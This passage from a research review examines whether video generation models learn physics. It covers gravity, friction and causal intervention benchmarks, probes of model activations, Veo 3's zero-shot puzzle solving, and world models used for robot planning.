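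The average of those two values is 9.3, close to Earth's 9.8. Averaging benchmark results over seeds could therefore make it look as if the model had learned roughly the right gravity, even though each seed produced a different wrong value.

The pattern doesn't fit the 2024 account neatly. Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether the models fell back on a single default value or on the nearest familiar one, and neither explanation fitted any of the eight cases with enough data. But the opening frames showed the 2024 models the ball's speed, whereas these models mostly had to take the value from text. If a model ignores the requested value, its output doesn't show how it would extrapolate from that value.

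The evidence is also limited in places. For 10 of the 18 model-quantity pairs, the software couldn't fit the motion in any of the ordinary test clips. Only five pairs allowed a slope estimate, and two of those estimates were too uncertain to count against the models. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and plain shapes on plain backgrounds don't look much like their training footage.

### Changing the outcome

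In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more natural scenes. They simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a book sliding into a can, and varied gravity, friction and initial speed. Ten models generated 4,000 videos from 100 test cases, with four styles of prompt for each case.

To estimate a physical parameter such as friction from a generated video, a program replays the same scene in the simulator with different values of that parameter until the motion matches. It has to hold the other parameters fixed. An object sliding on a level surface, for example, slows down at a rate of $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is gravitational acceleration, so doubling the friction and halving the gravity would produce the same motion.

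The team also looked for tipping points. In the simulator, only the faster of two books knocks the can onto a shelf. A model passes the pair test if it gets the outcome right at both speeds. The table shows the recovered errors over all prompts, and the accuracy on outcomes when the prompts were detailed:

| Source of video | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Single outcomes near a tipping point | Both outcomes of a pair |
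|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator footage | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | – | – |
| MiniMax H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% | 18.7% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 62.2% | 14.8% |
| Wan 2.2, larger version | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 59.3% | 42.1% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 50.0% | 0% |

An error of 73.5% means that a request for Earth's gravity would produce about 2.6 or 17 metres per second squared. In one case, MiniMax H3 was asked for the Moon's gravity and produced 11.8, more than Earth's. Some of the largest errors overstate the problem, because the team counted a video as 100% wrong if its motion was unmeasurable. Checking whether the results rank in the same order as the requests partly avoids this, but the models did poorly there too. Across the ten models, the correlation between requested and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for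 simulator footage.

PhysRVG shows most clearly why the pair test matters. Objects in its videos barely move, so it produces the same outcome on both sides of a tipping point. It therefore gets half of the single cases right but never both cases in a pair. Guessing each outcome at random would pass 25% of the pairs, and with detailed prompts only the larger Wan 2.2 model did better.

Ordinary measures of visual similarity did not detect the problem. On three of these measures, a video that repeated its first frame scored better than all ten models, because a frozen object often matches the correct video more closely than one that moves to the wrong place.

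The team fine-tuned a smaller version of Wan 2.2 on the simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction and tested it on the other four. On those four, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the fine-tuned version, and its speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. But the four kinds used familiar objects and familiar ranges of gravity, friction and speed, so in the terms of the 2024 experiments they tested new combinations rather than extrapolation. Across all 100 test cases, the fine-tuned versions passed no more than 15% of the outcome pairs. Among the gravity results that the team could check for both outcome and gravity, 929 of 2,385 had the right outcome but badly wrong gravity, so a correct outcome is weak evidence of correct dynamics.

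### A likely future and a caused one

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on chains of events rather than single collisions. Its benchmark, CausalCascade, has 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off others, such as a row of dominoes that releases a ball. The models received each scene's opening image and a prompt.

The researchers compared where things moved in the generated videos with where they moved in the simulator. The average overlap was 0.194 when they ignored timing and 0.043 when the movement also had to happen at the right moment. More detailed prompts helped the models show the right events, but helped much less with how those events unfolded. When the prompt spelled out the whole chain of events instead of describing only the starting scene, scores for whether the right events happened rose from 0.193 to 0.325,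 while the overlap in space and time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. Stretching and shifting the generated videos in time to fit the simulator raised that overlap to just 0.104.

The intervention test changed one object by deleting it, moving it, resizing it or altering its mass. Each of the 225 test pairs has an original scene and a changed one, and the simulator shows what should differ between them. If someone removes a domino from the middle of a row, the dominoes after it should stay standing, and those before it should fall exactly as they did in the original scene. Li, Xu and colleagues scored the expected change ("effect") separately from what should stay the same ("preserve").

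The models did poorly on both. Some produced nearly the same video after a change that should have mattered. Others changed the wrong things, and the best scores for leaving unaffected motion alone were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Many videos failed before they showed a chain of causes. In an audit of 90 videos, 84% of first failures were basic, such as objects not staying consistent or an expected event not happening.

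These overlap scores are probably too strict. A slight difference in how the first domino falls can send a later ball in another direction, so a physically plausible video could diverge from the simulator's version. The low absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, but ignoring a missing domino is still an error.

### Do small models in toy worlds predict large ones?

Defenders of video models could object that the 2024 networks had at most a few hundred million parameters and were trained without footage of real objects. The PISA result supports this objection somewhat, since a network with general video training learned to simulate falling objects far better than the same network without that training.

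Gravity tests on large released models go against it. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six models, including Veo 3, a picture of a ball in mid-air. The balls fell as if gravity were between 1.5 and 2.3 metres per second squared on average. Slow motion alone could produce that, so the team also dropped two identical balls from different heights in the same video. Their falling times should satisfy

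$$\frac{t_1^2}{t_2^2}=\frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

whatever the scale, the playback speed or the strength of gravity. The models broke this rule. In Veo 3's videos the higher ball took 6.7 frames longer, on average, than the lower one to cover the same distance. The larger versions of Wan and Cosmos did no better than the smaller ones, although two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

PhysResponse extends the evidence to 2026 models, including MiniMax H3, which came second of eight in the physics benchmark by Gao and colleagues. The objection still partly applies to the strongest models. Neither PhysResponse nor CausalCascade includes Seedance 2.5, which led that benchmark, or Google's latest models, so these might not fail by as much.

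Thozhiyoor and colleagues also found an easy way to partly fix the problem. They trained a small add-on for Wan on 100 clips of single falling balls. The average implied gravity rose from 1.8 to 6.4, though individual results still ranged from 1.2 to 16.6. Motion also improved on two-ball drops and slopes, which were not in the training clips. These results suggest that Wan had learned something useful about falling that its ordinary output did not reflect.

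### Do the prompts convey the change?

Text is a poor way to specify physics. Captions rarely mention friction coefficients, so a model has had little chance to learn what a coefficient of 0.28 should look like. The results partly support this. When the PhysResponse prompts left out the expected outcomes, no model passed more than 12% of the pairs, while the best score with outcomes included was 42.1%. Adding a component that feeds the numbers directly into the model also lowered the errors, though some of that gain may have come from the extra training.

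But that improvement came from prompts that described the correct outcome, so it is evidence that the models can follow a description. Other tests don't depend on the text. For the 2024 models, the opening frames showed the ball's speed. In CausalCascade, deleting or moving an object changes the opening picture, yet the models responded poorly to those changes too. Khanbayov and Kurban gave DynamiCrafter an additional frame showing where the projectile should be midway, and the implied gravity fell to about zero whatever the true value was. Thozhiyoor and colleagues added the ball's height and size and the camera's distance to their prompts, and Veo 3's average gravity fell from 2.3 to 1.6.

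Poor prompts can therefore explain part of the failure to produce a requested value, but not why two balls in the same video fall under different gravity.

### People get physics wrong too

People catch balls and cross roads even though many expect a heavy ball to fall faster than a light one of the same size, and few could say how far a ball drops in its first half-second. If a person can have a useful model of the world without knowing physical laws, then getting the value of gravity wrong doesn't prove that a video generator lacks one.

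This is good evidence against the claim that the models have learned nothing about physics, but it is less useful to someone who wants to use one as a simulator. An engineer testing a robot's grip, for example, needs to know what happens at a given friction. The models' errors also differ in kind from human ones. A person who misjudges a fall doesn't expect a red square to become a ball because it is red, or a slow ball to reverse direction because most balls are fast.

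These tests are also limited because they all judge the finished video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video networks trained without any physics term in the loss learned to reproduce the laws it tested "to varying degrees", and warns that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law". *The Invisible Hand of Physics* supports this warning by detecting signals of physical plausibility inside models whose videos broke the same laws.

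## Is there a model of the world inside a realistic video generator?

A realistic video generator probably contains a partial model of the world. Researchers can read physical facts, such as the strength of gravity in a clip, from the internal activity of video generators, so training on video seems to produce some representation of how scenes behave. But the generators don't reliably use those facts. In one test, the best of twelve open models rated a physically possible clip as more likely than an impossible one only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Video models also solve some visual puzzles that nobody trained them on, but rarely without breaking a rule.

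### The argument from realism

OpenAI bases its claim that larger video models will become simulators of the physical world on an argument about prediction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made similar claims about the company's Veo models, according to The Decoder.

What happens next in a video depends on facts that the picture may not show, such as how fast a ball is moving or how heavy it is. If $s$ stands for those facts, the best possible prediction is

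$$p(v_{\text{future}}\mid v_{\text{past}})=\int p(v_{\text{future}}\mid s)\;p(s\mid v_{\text{past}})\,ds$$

An ideal predictor works out which states of the world fit the footage so far, predicts what each would lead to, and weights the results by how probable each state is. Real footage is too varied for a network to keep predicting well by memorising clips, so training that keeps reducing prediction error should favour networks that represent the causes of what the footage shows. With enough footage, a large enough network should learn physics because that is the most efficient way to predict.

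Language models are the main precedent. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that language models acquired general abilities from large-scale training on the simple task of continuing text, and that video models now have the same ingredients.

The argument is a good reason to expect some physics inside the network, but the amount depends on how much of the training error comes from getting physics wrong. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 314 of the 921,600 pixels in a 720p frame. If the model draws it in the wrong place, the pixels are wrong both there and where the ball should be, about 0.07% of the frame. Drawing grass slightly better across half the frame could reduce the error by more than correcting the ball's position.

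### Why realism might not be enough

Only a small share of pixels depend on physics, which is close to a complaint made by Yann LeCun, who was head of AI research at Meta when Sora appeared. In The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, LeCun called modelling the world by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure". He prefers networks like V-JEPA 2, which predict learned features and can ignore unpredictable details. His prediction of failure has held up poorly for video quality, since diffusion models handle uncertainty by sampling one possible video at a time, but whether generating pixels is wasteful is still an open question.

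A different objection is that many mechanisms can produce the same pixels. An animator could get the positions of a falling ball from a formula, traced film or a table of standard spacings, and the drawings would be identical. *No, Sora Has Not "Learned Physics"* makes a related distinction between how the world works, which a physics engine computes, and how it looks. It argues that Sora captures only the look, citing levitating chairs and basketballs that pass through the rim and explode. Those errors show that whatever Sora had learned was incomplete, but they can't show that it had learned nothing.

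A program that samples likely videos does not have to obey physical laws. A law rules out some events completely, while a learned distribution spreads its probability smoothly across similar videos. A clip in which a ball accelerates 10% too slowly differs from a correct clip in very few pixels, so a model could easily assign them almost the same probability.

In his 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière doubted that Sora runs a step-by-step simulation as a physics engine does, but thought that its internal representations might still encode properties of three-dimensional scenes and physical events. Researchers can investigate whether they do by looking inside the network.

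Some researchers prefer to answer this question by definition. The Decoder describes a 2026 paper that requires a world model to be grounded in perception, interact with its environment and have long-term memory, which excludes text-to-video systems. This definition is reasonable for choosing a simulator, but a system that accepts no actions could still have learned a lot about how objects move.

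### What would count as understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for understanding physics.

By a behavioural standard, a model understands falling if its videos show objects falling correctly under conditions its training didn't cover, such as the Moon's gravity. The intervention tests described earlier apply this standard, and current models mostly fail them.

On another reading, a model understands the ball behind the screen if part of its internal state encodes the ball's position and speed, lasts while the ball is hidden, and determines when the ball comes out. This state doesn't have to be complete. Wu, Luo and colleagues note that, in general, the state a model represents is not equal to the state of the world.

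The strictest reading requires the model to have learned the law of falling itself, as a general rule that it can apply to any height and any planet. A dog that catches a stick presumably tracks the stick's motion in some way, but it doesn't know the law. Most claims for video generators are about the dog's kind of understanding, so a generator's failure to meet the strictest standard would not refute them.

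### Reading the activations

A network's activations are the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a particular clip. To find out what they contain, researchers use a probe, a small model that they train to predict some fact about the clip from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\hat y$ is the estimate of a quantity such as gravity, and the probe learns $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. If the probe also works on new clips, the activations contain the quantity in a form that is easy to read.

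*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) reviews several studies that found this kind of information. Linear probes recovered depth and other scene geometry from an image diffusion model, and speed and acceleration from the middle layers of video encoders, which are networks that analyse video without generating it.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations* (2026) tested the video generators Wan, CogVideoX and Open-Sora. It measured how well a linear probe could recover physical quantities from the transformer's activations at successive stages of denoising. The baseline was a similar probe on the transformer's noisy input. For gravity and the angle of a throw, the activation probe scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than the baseline in every model, even with the cleanest input tested. For quantities that describe a rolling object, the advantage shrank as the input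 became cleaner, because the clean latent already held the information. The activation probe could recover an object's angle of approach from Wan and CogVideoX but not from Open-Sora, where it scored slightly below the baseline.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* tested whether a video generator's activations encode physical plausibility. The researchers ran the generating process approximately backwards, from a real video to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the network's activations along the way. A linear probe on those activations could separate plausible videos from implausible ones, while a linear probe on the clean latent did no better than chance. Plausibility was easiest to decode at intermediate depth, and the activations also encoded quantitative physical parameters.

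It is tempting to conclude that the transformer created this information, but mathematics rules that out. If $Y$ is a fact about the clip, $X$ is the network's input and $H=f(X)$ is a layer's activations, then

$$I(Y;H)\le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can't add information about the clip. It can, however, make information easier for a simple probe to extract, as *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models* explains. The latent must already have contained the evidence of plausibility in some tangled form, and the transformer untangled it. That is still an achievement, since a transition rule also needs position and speed in a usable form.

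How directly physical information can be read from a model's activations depends on the test. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics* (2026) compared simple probes with more powerful ones on two benchmarks. On MVP, which uses pairs of nearly identical videos, linear probes were weak for every family of models, including the video generator LTX-Video. Probes that could combine information across time did much better, but their success is weaker evidence about the network, because a powerful probe may compute the physics from raw cues in the activations.

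### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose a layer passes on just two numbers, $h_1$ for the ball's position and $h_2$ for gravity, and the next layer computes

$$\text{output}=3h_1+0\cdot h_2$$

A probe would recover gravity perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ would never change the video. The probe succeeds because a researcher trained it to extract gravity, and the rest of the network may not use that information.

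Something similar may explain conflicting evidence on CogVideoX. A probe can read gravity from its activations, but in Khanbayov and Kurban's test the gravity requested in the prompt barely affected how the object fell. The network apparently represents how fast an object is falling in a clip it processes, but can't set that speed from a prompt when it generates a clip.

A probe might also succeed even if the activations contain nothing more than the picture. At every denoising step, the network estimates what the finished video will look like, and anyone could measure the ball's speed from that estimate. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models* therefore proposes a stricter baseline, requiring a probe to recover more from the activations than from the model's own estimate of the clean result. The paper applies the idea mainly to models that generate human movement, but the same check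 would be useful for video generators.

The most direct test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. If shifting them in the direction that the probe associates with stronger gravity makes the ball fall faster, the network uses that direction. Researchers have steered a video encoder's physical predictions this way. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* also includes interventions, but describes the causal evidence as partial and warns that its probes don't demonstrate an explicit representation of laws.

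### Which video does the model think is likelier?

Another approach uses the model's own training objective instead of a trained probe. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video models assign a higher likelihood to a physically valid video than to an invalid one. The idea comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

1. The researchers used the 3D program Blender to simulate 12 kinds of event, such as a swinging pendulum, a falling droplet and a moving shadow.
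2. For each kind they made ten variations with different objects, textures and settings. Every variation had valid videos and invalid ones that looked the same except for a single violation, such as a ball that bounced too high or a shadow that disappeared.
3. They added identical noise to both videos of a pair and measured how accurately the model predicted that noise. A lower error stands in for a higher likelihood.
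4. They counted how often the model did no better on the valid video than on the invalid one. This share is the plausibility preference error, and guessing gives 50%.

The table shows the three best models and the worst of the twelve.

| Model | Pendulum | Falling ball | Waving cloth | River | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 21.7% | 51.7% | 77.1% | 68.0% | 43.6% |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 13.3% | 56.7% | 34.3% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
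| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 31.7% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 68.0% | 43.8% |
| AnimateDiff | 51.7% | 60.0% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% |

Results varied widely around these averages. Wan strongly preferred valid pendulum videos but was slightly worse than chance on a falling ball, one of the simplest events in the benchmark. Individual figures are uncertain because each event has only ten variations, but an error near 80% is too high to be bad luck. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible videos are easier to model than possible ones. For example, a cloth that ripples in a simplified way could be easier to denoise than one that moves correctly.

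Yuan and colleagues also see reasons for optimism. Newer models did better than older ones, and errors generally fell as models, training sets and clip lengths grew. The larger Wan 2.1 beat the smaller one by about four points, but CogVideoX-5B did slightly worse than CogVideoX-2B. The measure had almost no correlation with aesthetic quality, and its ranking of the models agreed moderately with people's ratings of the physics in generated videos (rank correlation 0.44).

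In LikePhys, a lower denoising error doesn't strictly prove that the model assigns a video a higher likelihood, because the error only bounds the likelihood and the bound may be looser for one video than for the other. The method also requires access to the model's noise predictions, which rules out closed systems like Veo 3 and Seedance. Within those limits, LikePhys fits the probing results well. Probes can find signs of plausibility in a network's activations, but the network's scoring of videos barely reflects them.

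### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun's position implies that models which predict features should do better on such tests. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, a group at Meta that included LeCun, reported in 2025 that they do. They showed pairs of possible and impossible videos to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, and measured its surprise, the gap between the features it predicted for the next frames and the features of the real ones:

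$$\text{surprise}=\lVert \hat f_{t+1}-f_{t+1}\rVert$$

IntPhys is a benchmark that pairs physically possible and impossible videos of simple simulated scenes. V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in about 98% of the pairs. A network that predicted pixels performed close to chance, as did language models that accept video. Even V-JEPA models trained on only a week of unique footage beat chance.

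That is the best evidence for predicting features, but it is limited. The pixel-predicting network fills in masked parts of a video and is not a large diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't directly cover systems like Sora. Yuan and colleagues note that the surprise test is hard to adapt to generators that work from text. The IntPhys scenes are also simple.

IntPhys 2, a 2025 sequel with more complex scenes, tests four principles, including that objects keep existing when hidden and that solid things don't pass through each other. Most models scored around chance level (50%), while people were almost perfect. V-JEPA's advantage on simple scenes therefore did not extend to a general grasp of objects. In the 2026 probing comparison, V-JEPA, the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2 and LTX-Video also scored near chance on IntPhys 2, with linear probes reaching about 48–51% on its measure of surprise.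 Predicting features may still be a more efficient way to learn, but these results don't show that it is enough, or that predicting pixels prevents a model from learning the same things.

### Puzzles that nobody trained Veo 3 to solve

Wiedemer and colleagues studied the output of Google's Veo 3 to look for abilities that its training objective did not target. They gave the model an image and a text instruction, with no further training, and analysed 18,384 generated videos. The tests included 62 informal tasks, ranging from removing objects from a pile in a safe order to solving simple Sudokus, and seven tasks with numerical scores.

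In one of the scored tasks, a red circle had to slide through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. On 5 × 5 grids, Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts on 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier. If every maze were equally hard, a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts would require a 14% chance per attempt, because $1-0.86^{10}\approx0.78$. The same calculation gives Veo 2 about 1.5% per attempt, so the success rate per attempt rose about ninefold between versions, while the ten-attempt rate rose less than sixfold.

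Other results were uneven:

- When told to separate the objects in a picture by colour, Veo 3 scored 0.74 on overlap with the correct outlines, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana. The score fell to 0.66 when the prompt asked for a white background instead of a green one, perhaps because green screens are common in video.
- It traced edges less accurately than a specialised program (0.77 against 0.90), though some of its edge maps had more detail than the human-made answers.
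- In visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size to a new object. On reflections and rotations it did worse than the 33% that guessing would give, which suggests a consistent wrong habit.

Wiedemer and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that such scores are lower bounds, because a different prompt can reveal an ability that the first one missed. On one symmetry task, the best and worst prompts were 64 percentage points apart. Their argument is fair, but this sensitivity to prompts makes the abilities hard to rely on. Their informal standard is also generous, since they take any success rate above zero in twelve attempts as a sign that the model has the ability. A model that moved objects at random would sometimes pass an easy task.

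Some of the solutions may also have come from the language model that Google's interface uses to rewrite prompts before they reach Veo. The paper says this is probably true of the Sudoku solutions. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, the team checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the solution from the image alone. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have solved those tasks, which makes them better evidence of the video model's own abilities.

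### How the puzzle results have held up

Reactions to the Veo 3 results were mixed. *Thinking with Video* (2025) extended the approach to text problems and proposed video generation as a general way for AI to reason. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and judged it "not yet reliable". The model handled short movements and local detail well, but had trouble with long chains of causes, strict geometry and abstract logic. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of six leading models varied strongly across kinds of reasoning.

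The most informative follow-up, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), grades whether a video follows the rules of a task as well as whether it completes the task. It has 27 tasks with realistic pictures, such as driving a toy car through a maze on a carpet or packing a beach bag with suitable items. Gemini 3 Flash judged how much of the task each video completed and how often it broke the rules. The score multiplies completion by the average mark across the rules, and a single violation of a rule halves the mark for that rule. A video in which the car reached the goal but broke one of five rules once would therefore score 90%. A stricter measure counts only flawless videos.

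| | Score | Flawless videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 97.1% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |

People had an easier job, because they could draw the answer on the picture or describe it instead of producing a video. He and colleagues also kept only tasks on which some models succeeded and others failed in a trial, so the scores depend on that selection. Even so, the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Typical errors included a cup that stayed put on a tilted laptop and a second car that appeared halfway through a maze. In some videos the model skipped straight to the goal state, much as earlier generators teleported a basketball into the hoop.

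Many failures come from carrying out a solution rather than finding it, since spelling out the whole solution in the prompt helped only a little. Extra training helped more, but mostly on similar tasks. He and colleagues tested a version of Wan 2.2 trained on a million synthetic puzzles from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026). Its score rose from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks with the same structure as its training puzzles, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure, and it fell on tasks that depended on the order of events. Models in the physics experiments also learned what their training covered and extended it only modestly.

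### Does a video model work out the answer as it denoises?

If a generator has a usable model of the scene, we might see it use that model while it generates the video. Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that reasoning happens from frame to frame, like the written steps of a language model. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that it happens over the denoising steps instead, which makes sense for a model that works on all the frames at once.

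Wang, Cai and colleagues decoded the network's guess at the finished video at successive steps. Early guesses for a maze often showed several faint paths at once, and later ones showed a single path. They found overlapping candidates like these in 72% of 200 examples, and describe the process as a search in which the network discards bad options and can correct its own mistakes.

The faint paths have a simpler explanation. When several outcomes are possible, a network's best single prediction is a blurry average of them, and the average of two paths looks like two faint paths. The network must have some information about which paths are candidates, but overlapping images don't show that it compares them. Wang, Cai and colleagues reply that the candidates are too coherent to be ordinary blur and appear more often in a model with extra training on puzzles.

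Their other main experiment has a similar weakness. Replacing every frame with noise at one denoising step cut the score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less harm. But replacing every frame destroys the whole video at that step, while replacing one frame leaves the others, which the model can use to rebuild it. The size of the drop therefore partly reflects how much information the noise removed.

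To count corrections directly, He and colleagues decoded the guesses of four open models at several points and labelled how the visible solution changed. Between any two points, fewer than 1% of the videos went from a wrong solution to a correct one. In the middle of the process, about a quarter switched from one wrong solution to another. From step 20 to step 40, 91% did not change. Models that seldom find a correct solution have few chances to show a correction, so a stronger generator might do better. For the models tested, though, the answer is largely fixed as soon as it becomes visible, and the remaining steps mostly sharpen the picture.

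## Can agents plan and train inside generated video?

Agents can plan and train inside generated video over short stretches and in settings close to the training data. Robots have moved objects by planning with a learned model, and an agent that practised only inside a model's predictions has mined diamonds in the real *Minecraft*. Several video simulators rank robot control programs in nearly the same order as real trials. The gains from planning are smallest where a robot has to handle objects, and some models show a task succeeding when the real attempt would fail.

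Usefulness to an agent tests a video model's ability to simulate a chain of events, which Yue and colleagues call planning, rather than how its video looks. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls a model "actionable" only if its predictions measurably improve something like planning, learning or evaluation. The survey's example is a person reaching for a cup, who expects a certain weight and shapes the hand to fit but rarely pictures the scene in detail.

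### Choosing among imagined paths

An agent plans with a world model in a loop that engineers call model predictive control:

1. The agent looks at the scene and proposes several sequences of actions.
2. The world model rolls out each sequence to predict where it would lead.
3. A scoring rule measures how far each predicted end is from the goal.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence.
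5. It looks again and starts over.

In symbols, the agent looks for the sequence

$$a^*_{1:T}=\arg\min_{a_{1:T}}\; d\big(P(s,a_{1:T}),\,g\big)$$

where $P(s,a_{1:T})$ is the model's prediction after $T$ actions from state $s$, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the distance between them.

Suppose a robot has to reach a doorway two metres ahead, with a stool in the way, and compares three paths. The table shows how far from the doorway each path would actually end, and the distances two faulty models predict.

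| Path | Real distance | Model that adds 0.5 m to everything | Model that loses the stool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left around the stool | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Right around the stool | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 0.6 m |
| Straight ahead | 1.2 m (blocked) | 1.7 m | 0.1 m |
| **Path chosen** | **Left** | **Left** | **Straight** |

The model with the constant error is wrong about every path by the same amount, so it still picks the best one. The other model is exactly right about two paths and has a smaller average error (0.37 metres against 0.5), but it sends the robot into the stool. A planner needs the model to get the differences between options right, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

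A robot that looks again after each action can correct some mistakes. If the stool disappears only late in a rollout, the robot will predict the collision as it gets closer, because the collision then falls in the early, more accurate part of the rollout. If the model leaves the stool out of every prediction, the robot will keep driving at it.

### From recorded drives to real robots

Bar and colleagues tested the planning of their Navigation World Model (NWM) on recorded robot drives. They gave NWM a photograph of the goal, had it plan two seconds of movement, and compared the plan with the path the robot had actually taken. NWM's average position error was 1.13, compared with 1.93 for NoMaD, a navigation policy (a program that turns what a robot sees into movements). When NWM could only choose among 32 paths proposed by NoMaD, its plan could be no better than the best of them, and the error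 was 1.78.

No robot acted on these plans, so the results are evidence about the plans but not about driving. Bar and colleagues also report that NWM often fails to simulate moving pedestrians. In unfamiliar places, its predicted views gradually come to resemble its training footage.

Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, to plan and carry out tasks on real robot arms. They ran ten trials per task in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

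The results also show that V-JEPA 2-AC planned only a short way ahead. It succeeded in only 25% of trials when the task was just to grasp the box, a lower rate than for picking it up and placing it, which includes a grasp. This is probably because the model received one picture of the goal for a grasp but three for the longer task, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. People had therefore done the long-range planning by choosing the intermediate pictures. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

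### Rendering frames or predicting features

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts features, with Nvidia's video generation model Cosmos. They trained Cosmos on the same robot recordings and used it in the same planning loop on the same graphics processor, with ten trials per task.

| | Cosmos (generates video) | V-JEPA 2-AC (predicts features) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
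| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |
| Candidates per round, over ten rounds | 80 | 800 |
| Time to choose one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

To plan each action, Cosmos evaluated 800 candidates in 240 seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds, which is 150 times faster per candidate. At these speeds, planning an 18-action pick-and-place task takes over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

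The difference in computing time is so large that most objections would not overturn it, but the difference in success is harder to interpret. Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from, and the team that adapted it had built the competing model. Assran and colleagues describe their test as the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so further tuning might improve its results.

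Video models have become faster since, but faster sampling can make them worse at comparing robot policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies inside several world models. With only two sampling steps, models with latents trained just to reconstruct frames ranked the Octo policy above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. Models with latents trained to be predictable over time kept the real order. *Pondering the Way* (2026) avoids simulating many candidate routes. Given a picture of the goal, its model generates a route and the views along it together.

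Rendering still has one decisive advantage over predicting features, because most robot policies take camera images as input and can only be trained or tested in a simulator that produces them. A robot can still use a feature predictor to choose its movements.

### Appearance against control

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models help an agent that already has some ability. In most tests, a vision-language model proposed plans, a video model simulated them, and the agent chose one, acted and looked again. The tests ran in conventional simulators, so the researchers could measure success directly.

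In one task, the agent had to find the spot where a photograph was taken. It succeeded in 51 of 144 episodes (35.4%) without a world model and in 67 (46.5%) with the best one, an adapted version of Wan 2.2. In robot manipulation, the best model raised success from 44.5% to 46.5% of 200 episodes, a gain of only four successes that could be chance. Unadapted video models did not improve manipulation. Predicting how a room looks from a new position is apparently much easier than predicting what happens when a gripper touches something.

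Training a model on recorded actions and their results mattered more than starting from a better video generator. Stable Video Diffusion, a small model from 2023, reached 43.1% on the navigation task after this training. The much larger and newer Wan 2.2 reached the same figure without it. On another task, recognising a partly hidden object, success across models rose with controllability but not reliably with visual quality.

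"Controllability" is a slightly misleading name for what Zhang and colleagues measured. They compared each predicted view with the true view after the same action, so a model that followed the action perfectly but produced blurry images would also score lower. The result is better read as showing that an agent benefits from accurate predictions but not necessarily from attractive ones.

In *WorldArena* (2026), a later benchmark, the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the highest visual scores but did not lead on robot-specific measures. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that two specialised robot models, Ctrl-World and IRASim, were more than three times as accurate as the commercial models at reproducing trajectories.

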